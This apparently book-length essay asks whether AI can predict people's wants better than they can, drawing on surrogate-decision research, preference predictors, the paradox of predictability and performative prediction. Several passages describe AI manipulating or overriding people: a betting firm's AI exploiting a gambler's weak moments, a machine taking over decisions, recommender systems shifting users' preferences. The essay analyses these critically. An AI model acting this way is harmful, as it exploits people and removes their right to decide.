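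Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, applied a similar idea to machines in a 2004 essay called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, while giving him box B would follow what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on those wishes where they agree.

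These theories leave the most room for an AI to know what people want better than they do. A doctor knows more about dehydration than Lonnie does, and someone who has seen inside the boxes knows which one Fred should ask for. But in both examples the person's goal is clear, and he lacks only a fact about how to reach it. Martin's case is different because he already knows that he is losing money.

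His case raises the usual objections. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who had absorbed all the relevant information might have changed so much that the original person would have no reason to care what the changed one wanted. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that one person can't have some experiences together. To compare a life of gambling with a life without it, the ideal Martin would have to know what each is like, but nobody can remember the excitement of a big win and also know how life feels to a man who never had one. The ideal Martin might also look down on the real one, and his conclusions might depend on whether he learned about the money or the boredom first.

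A simulation can't answer all of this, but it would let its owner test the last point. The owner could give a thousand copies of Martin the same facts in different orders, give each copy a simulated year to think, and ask what they would want for the original. If 950 said he should stop, that would be good evidence about his considered preference, and Martin couldn't have gathered that evidence himself. If their answers depended on which facts they read first, he probably would have no single considered preference. The owner would still have to decide what counts as reflection, which requires another normative assumption. For example, a copy that changes its mind after reading bank statements has presumably reflected, but one that changes its mind after a week without sleep presumably hasn't.

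### Do relatives know what patients want?

Doctors often have to act on what an unconscious or severely confused patient would have wanted. Under the law or medical ethics in much of the world, they should ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to make the choice the patient would have made. This standard is called substituted judgement, and researchers have spent decades testing how well surrogates meet it.

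In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients, who were able to decide for themselves, said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in imaginary situations. Their surrogates separately guessed their answers and were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed.

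That review found that talking about it beforehand didn't help either, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy.

The same three researchers, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, then compared surrogates with a crude rule in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The rule, drawn from opinion surveys, was that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It used no information about the patient except the medical situation. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent.

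Husbands and wives may still know something, since they may be right about different patients than the rule is. But an accuracy figure can look impressive simply because most people want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports an extreme case, in which 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates predicted the answers with 96 per cent accuracy, but someone who always guessed yes would have scored 97.5 per cent.

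A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The surrogates also said yes 195 times. They identified one of the five patients who didn't want the drug. If their answers had been unrelated to the patients', the two would have agreed in about 95.1 per cent of cases (0.975² + 0.025²). Corrected for this chance agreement, κ is about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

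Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports, from a review of earlier studies, that about 30 per cent change their wishes about end-of-life care in ways nobody could have predicted. So even a surrogate who remembers exactly what a patient said may be wrong about what the patient would say now.

### AI predictors for patients

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from his age, sex, religion and similar facts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggested fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own writing and records instead. Nobody has finished and tested the full system they described, as the group acknowledged two years later.

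The closest attempt so far is simpler. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data in health records, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers more accurately than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. As with the stroke example, we should also ask how often guessing the same answer for everyone would have been right, which the comparison with partners doesn't show.

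Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, find these results encouraging. They also cite a study in which a language model built from interviews predicted people's attitudes with "about 85%" accuracy. That figure appears to be the ratio for Park's digital twins, not the share of answers the twins got right. There is even less evidence about individuals in medicine. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* gives GPT-4's accuracy in predicting average patient choices as around 70 per cent, and says it is unclear whether such models can predict how one patient differs from another.

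Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version faces a dilemma. If a patient's emails reveal what he wanted, doctors and relatives can read them. If they don't, the model will fall back on what people like him tend to want and present it in his voice. There is a real danger that the model will invent a plausible answer. But there is also a middle case, in which thousands of messages each contain a slight hint and no relative has time to read them all. An experiment could test whether a model can combine such hints correctly.

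Such an experiment would have to use people who can still say what they want. Once a patient has lost capacity, nobody can check a prediction with him, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed his view. Researchers therefore compare predictions with what healthy people say about imagined illnesses. Because the person's own answers are the standard, a machine may well come to know a patient's wishes better than his wife does, but not better than he does.

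### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on much broader wishes. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of life stories and said which life in each pair they would prefer for themselves. Each story was a few paragraphs long, with details such as income, marriage, hardship at work and age at death. The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, before publishing any results, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training.

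They reported correlations, which translate roughly into these figures:

| What the prediction used | Choices it got right |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4's immediate choice | 66% |
| GPT-5.4's choice after reasoning | 68% |
| What most people truly prefer in each pair | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 74% |
| What the person truly prefers | 85% |

The rows about what people "truly prefer" depend on a model of the noise in people's answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people choose by their real preference about 70 per cent of the time and as if at random the other 30. Someone who knew a person's real preference would therefore correctly predict all of the first kind of choice and half of the random ones, or 85 per cent in total.

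GPT-5.4 predicts a stranger's choice better than another stranger does, partly because it is less erratic. It also correctly identifies which option most people prefer in an estimated 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. But it seems to predict very little of how individuals differ. Its predictions hardly improved when the researchers gave it a person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then also her answers to eight questions about money, work, risk and long life. The researchers say it would be wrong to conclude that language models know our preferences better than we do.

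They also can't be certain whether the model has learned what people want or only people's biases in choosing. They did find one bias that the model doesn't share with people. When GPT-5.4 chose immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies predict individual behaviour on a huge scale. They mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to reply, share or linger, and so treat revealed preference as what the user wants. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the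 ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Without knowing which list each post came from, users then said whether they wanted to see others like it.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's posts only slightly higher than those in the plain list, by 0.06 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). The political posts it chose were much angrier than those in the plain list, and users rated them 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A system that can predict what will keep people reading may therefore be poor at predicting what they would ask to read.

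Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the posts that each user said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, but largely because it left out posts from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but no less towards the other. Many people might not approve of that if they thought about it, so people's stated preferences don't always reflect careful thought. The list was chosen from only about twenty posts per person, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a larger selection might give a better result.

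### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

Suppose an AI did know that Martin's considered preference was to stop gambling. If the AI belonged to the betting company, it could use this knowledge to send him a free bet on the morning he was most likely to weaken. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The point applies to people too, since a confidence trickster often understands what his victim longs for better than the victim's friends do.

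Young Americans who designed news feeds for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suspected that social media companies keep ranking posts by engagement because it suits the business, not because it reflects what users value. Their suspicion isn't evidence of the companies' motives, but if they are right, knowing users better wouldn't change the ranking. A company might also prefer to change what people want, which is a separate problem.

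### Accuracy and authority

An AI that did care about Martin's goals could still wrong him. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in their model, a machine trying to serve a person who pursues his own goal imperfectly gains by taking over his decisions. They call this "the darker side" of the argument that robots shouldn't always obey, and they note that their mathematics cannot yet represent self-determination.

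The same gap exists in substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors ought to do it. A preference predictor can help only with the factual question. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, and 21 of them liked the idea of a predictor. But a major theme was that the surrogate should determine how the decision is made, even over the patient's preferences. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor, because they had gone by what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

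That view can be challenged, since the patient's body is at stake and not the surrogate's. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which treatment a patient gets or who decides, and suggest finding out what patients think. Some would want the most accurate predictor. Others might want a husband to decide even if he would be wrong more often, because they trust him or because he will have to live with the result. If a hospital overruled him with a better prediction, the patient might get the treatment she would have chosen, but the hospital would have gone against her wish that he decide.

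When Martin joins a self-exclusion scheme on Sunday, he gives the betting companies permission to refuse his bets the following Saturday. An AI that locked his account without asking might be carrying out the same wish, and might even be more accurate about it than he is, but it would not have his permission.

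## Does a prediction still hold once the person hears it?

So far, Ruth hasn't heard any of the AI's forecasts about her. If it tells her on Monday that she will turn down Friday's job offer, hearing the forecast may change her decision. An AI that advises people can't avoid this problem, because Ruth can't use a forecast she never hears.

### Porridge or prunes

The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay published an argument about this in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1960. His *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* gives a short version. Suppose a woman's brain is completely deterministic, and an observer with unlimited powers of calculation knows its exact state and everything that will affect it. She is about to choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. MacKay accepts that the observer can predict her choice accurately if he keeps quiet. But if he shows her the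 prediction, reading it changes the brain state he based it on. If he revises the prediction to account for this, he then has to account for the effect of the revised one, and so on without end.

MacKay used this to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones. If you tell someone she is about to sneeze, she will sneeze anyway, but if you tell her she is about to choose porridge, you give her another chance to make up her mind. He concluded that people can be responsible for their choices even if their brains are deterministic.

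### Someone who always does the opposite

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to its simplest form. Suppose Ruth's daughter always does the opposite of what anyone predicts. On Friday a computer has to show her a slip of paper with a 1 on it if she will go out on Saturday, and a 0 if she will stay in. Call the number on the slip P and what she does A. The computer is right only if P = A. But she makes sure that A = 1 − P, so the computer needs a number for which

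P = 1 − P

and neither 0 nor 1 will do. This is the paradox of predictability. More data about the daughter wouldn't help, and neither would a faster computer.

The paradox doesn't depend on free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light when it is given the prediction "green", and a green light when it is given "red". Such a box is deterministic and easy to build.

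If the computer prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer, a silent observer can work out that it will print 0 and that the daughter will go out, and so can the computer. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that a predictor may have the correct prediction stored in its memory and still be unable to reveal it without making it false. So an AI could know what the daughter will do and have no way of telling her.

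Ismael explains why this is compatible with determinism. Deterministic laws fix the future only from the *complete* state of the universe. No predictor inside the universe can know that state, because something it hasn't yet had time to detect may always arrive and interfere. This limit hardly matters for predicting one teenager's Saturday, but the prediction's own influence on what she does matters much more. Astronomers can ignore the effect of their calculations on Jupiter's orbit, as Rummens and Cuypers note, but someone who tells a person what she will do can't ignore the effect on her.

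The philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that keeping a prediction secret doesn't always solve the problem. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Gijsbers's argument comes from Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose somebody claims to have a program that predicts what every other program will do. We can then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. Nobody has told our program the prediction, but the predictor still fails, because it either gets the answer wrong or never finishes.

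Takács's proof provides, for each predictor, one system that defeats it. The predictor may be right about all the others, so Takács goes too far in concluding that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example works but thinks it too artificial to reveal much about people. Ruth's daughter can't run an AI's forecasting program in her head, but if the same AI were on her phone, with the same data about her, she could ask it for the forecast and then do the opposite.

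Philosophers still disagree about what the paradox implies for determinism. Dorst argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that the existing solutions are inadequate. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable, but neither position gives the computer a correct number to print.

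### Announcements that come true

Most people aren't as stubborn as this. Suppose that if nobody says anything, there is a 0.8 chance that Ruth's daughter will revise for her exams on Sunday, but that she dislikes being told she will. If someone announces that the chance is p, the real chance becomes

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the AI announces 0.8, the chance drops to 0.4. If it corrects its announcement to 0.4, the chance becomes 0.6. Further corrections give 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525. This is the regress that MacKay described, but here the numbers close in on a single value. To find it, we set the announcement equal to the real chance:

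p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p = 0.8 / 1.5 ≈ 0.533

If the AI announces a 53.3 per cent chance, that is what the chance will be.

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast of an election can exist even if polls lead some voters to back the leader or the underdog. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) made a similar argument about forecasts of quantities such as prices. Some forecast will still be correct after it is announced if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the announced forecast changes. Suppose the forecast is a probability between 0 and 1. The actual probability can't be below 0 when the announced one is 0, or above 1 when the announced one is 1. So if we graph the actual probability against the announced one, a curve without jumps must meet the line where the two are equal.

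A pure contrarian has no such value because her response jumps. She revises if the AI announces a chance of one half or less and doesn't if it announces more, so the real chance is always 0 or 1 and never the number announced. If she tossed a coin on hearing "50 per cent", that announcement would be correct. Crowds usually respond more smoothly than individuals, since some voters change their minds at a small lead in the polls and others only at a large one. It can therefore be easier to publish a correct forecast about a million people than to give one person a correct forecast about herself.

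So MacKay was wrong to think that the regress never ends. He replied that a self-confirming forecast is correct only if the person believes it. If she disbelieves it, and it turns out false as a result, she has made no mistake. He counted a prediction as true only if it stayed true whether or not she heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find that standard implausible, because it would mean that her action can't depend on things that help to cause it.

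A self-confirming forecast may also be nearly useless. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives the correct chance p scores p(1 − p) on average. An AI that privately forecast 0.8 would score 0.16. If it instead announced the self-confirming forecast of 0.533, it would score 0.249, about the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 0.5.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if announced. Suppose Ruth's brother Martin, who wants to stop gambling, trusts the AI completely. If it gives a 90 per cent chance that he will bet on Saturday, he is discouraged, and the chance is 90 per cent. If it says 20 per cent, he is encouraged, and the chance is 20 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the AI can't choose between them on accuracy alone, and its choice will affect whether Martin bets. In the extreme case, which Rummens and Cuypers call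 a fatalist mechanism, someone always does what he hears he will do. An AI could predict such a person perfectly without knowing anything else about him.

### What Breuer and Wolpert proved

Two sets of theorems seem to give outsiders an advantage over the person herself. In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the possible present states of a system that contains the observer. An observer who is only part of the system can be in the same state, with the same memories and notes, while the rest of the system differs. She then cannot work out from her records which state the whole system is in. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system's behavior involves chance.

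An observer outside the system doesn't have this limit, so in principle an AI could learn more than Ruth can about the complete physical state of her body and brain. But she can know that she wants to leave her job without knowing where every molecule is. The AI has the same limit for any system that includes itself. If it plans to tell Ruth its forecast, it has to predict such a system, because the two of them will interact.

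In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) studied prediction and memory as well as measurement. He defines an inference device as anything that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe it belongs to, such as a computer or a scientist with a telescope. He proved that if any set-up of one device can occur together with any set-up of another, at most one of them can answer every question about the other's answers.

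To prove this, we can ask the first device whether the second will answer yes, and ask the second whether the first will answer no. Their answers are Y₁ and Y₂, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The first is right only if Y₁ = Y₂, and the second only if Y₂ = −Y₁, so they can't both be right. This is the same contradiction as with Ruth's daughter, although neither device is designed to be contrary and neither has to receive the other's answer.

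Each device is also unable to correctly answer some questions about itself. Ismael gives the example of asking a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". It will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no", but someone watching can know the right answer.

These results don't depend on chaos or quantum chance, and Wolpert says they would apply even to computers more powerful than Turing machines. He writes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to claim that enough knowledge of the present would make the future certain.

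The theorems give the AI an advantage over Ruth on certain questions about her own answers, but they give her the same advantage on questions about the AI's answers. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that no two devices can "strongly infer" each other. Strongly inferring a device roughly means being able to work out what it would answer however it was set up. So at most one of Ruth and the AI could do this to the other, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Either of them could still be right about nearly everything they care about. Nothing in Breuer's or Wolpert's work implies that an outsider will be better than Ruth at predicting whether she resigns.

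### When people believe that an AI has predicted them

People can react to knowing that a prediction exists, even if nobody tells them what it is. This is a problem for MacKay's view that an observer could avoid affecting someone's choice by keeping quiet. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested for this reaction with a game based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice.

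Participants could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted both. Participants knew that the AI had already made its prediction and that nothing they did could change what was in the boxes.

Taking both boxes paid $1 more, whatever the AI had predicted. But someone who trusts the AI may reason that people who take only the second box usually find $3 in it, while people who take both usually end up with $1. In the comparison groups, a random device determined what was in the second box. Another experiment replaced the boxes with imagined choices, such as whether to accept a second job interview when the first company had tried to predict whether you would.

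| Experiment | Gave up the sure gain without an AI prediction | Gave it up with an AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 200 people | 26% | 41% |
| Boxes, 601 people, no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45% |
| The same experiment, after a chat with the AI or trial draws from the random device | 15.3% | 42% |
| Imagined situations, 303 people | 10.6% | 26.7% |

The AI hadn't predicted anything. In the experiment with 601 people, participants guessed that it would predict their choices correctly about 62 per cent of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. Those who took one box trusted it about as much as those who took two, so trust alone doesn't explain the choice. The effect isn't limited to AI, since 36.6 per cent gave up the sure gain in the imagined situations when the predictor was a human expert.

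The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had tried something similar in 1992, telling 40 people that a predictor had studied their earlier answers. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that this wasn't a true Newcomb problem, partly because the participants had no good reason to believe in the predictor. The same is true of Naito and Shirado's game. Both experiments are therefore poor guides to what people would do if the predictor were accurate, but they also mean that an AI can change what people do without being able to predict it.

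In a fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. It always predicted that half of them would take one box and that the other half would take both. Those predicted to take one box hardly changed their behaviour. Among those predicted to take both, anyone who took only the second box found it empty, and by the last round only 30.6 per cent were still taking it alone. The AI's overall accuracy therefore rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions stayed the same.

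Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Much of it may be ordinary learning, since a person who keeps finding an empty box has good reason to take the dollar. But someone who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the AI was getting to know the players.

### Making people easier to predict

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that influence what they are about. Normally, the designer of a prediction system looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed set of data. If the model changes people's behaviour, the data depend on the model. Write θ for the model and D(θ) for the data that people produce once it is in use. The designer then wants a low value of

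PR(θ) = the average error of θ on D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that results from its use, so that retraining it on that data wouldn't change it. The 53.3 per cent announcement is stable in this sense. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people don't respond too strongly to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. If each extra point in the announcement had changed the daughter's chance of revising by more than a point, the AI's corrections would have grown instead of shrinking.

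A system can reduce the error by learning more about people, or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Suppose Martin bets on half of all Saturdays, with no pattern that anyone can find. The best possible forecast is 50 per cent every week, with an average Brier score of 0.25. If the betting company starts sending him a free bet every Saturday morning, and he then bets nine weeks out of ten, a forecast of 90 per cent scores an average of 0.09. The company's predictions have become much more accurate, but only because Martin now bets more often.

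A recommender system, which chooses what to show each user, could do this without anyone intending it. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained recommender systems on simulated users and found that systems rewarded for long-term engagement could learn to shift the users' preferences. But the researchers had decided how the simulated users would respond, so the result is evidence that such systems have an incentive to shift preferences, but it doesn't measure how much real people change.

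Experiments with real people have found smaller effects. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rate films again while seeing the site's supposed predictions of their ratings. The researchers had raised or lowered some of these predictions, and the users' new ratings moved in the same direction. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who saw an artificially high predicted rating before watching a television programme rated it higher afterwards than people who saw a low one. If a company scores such a system against its users' ratings, the system is credited with predicting opinions that it helped to produce.

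The evidence that recommender systems change more deeply held views is weaker. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones. After three months, these users were spending much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes hadn't changed measurably. The study doesn't rule out slower changes over years, or larger ones in people whose views are still forming.

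### What the AI can tell Ruth

An AI can still predict what Ruth will do better than she can, provided she doesn't see its forecasts until she has acted. Ideally she wouldn't even know they existed until then, since Naito and Shirado's participants behaved differently just because they thought a prediction existed. The forecasts are more useful to her employer, who can start looking for a replacement, than to Ruth, who can't see them until it is too late for them to help her decide.

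Some of what the AI knows about her stays true when she hears it. If experiments on her copy showed that her commute mattered more than her pay in her past choices, telling her won't change those choices, though it may change the next one. But a prediction that she will make a mistake may fail once she hears it. The AI might be right that she would give the wrong age for drawing her pension, but if it tells her so and explains the rule, she will probably give the right one, and the prediction will fail.

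Before Ruth makes a choice, the AI could tell her, "If I had kept quiet, you would probably have stayed." That can be true whatever she does next, and it may teach her something about her habits. She still has to decide what to do now that she has heard it. Ismael compares a decision to a self-fulfilling prediction, because whatever Ruth decides is the correct answer to the question of what she will decide. The AI could try to predict how she will respond to its remark, but it would have to keep that prediction to itself or find one that stays true when she hears it.
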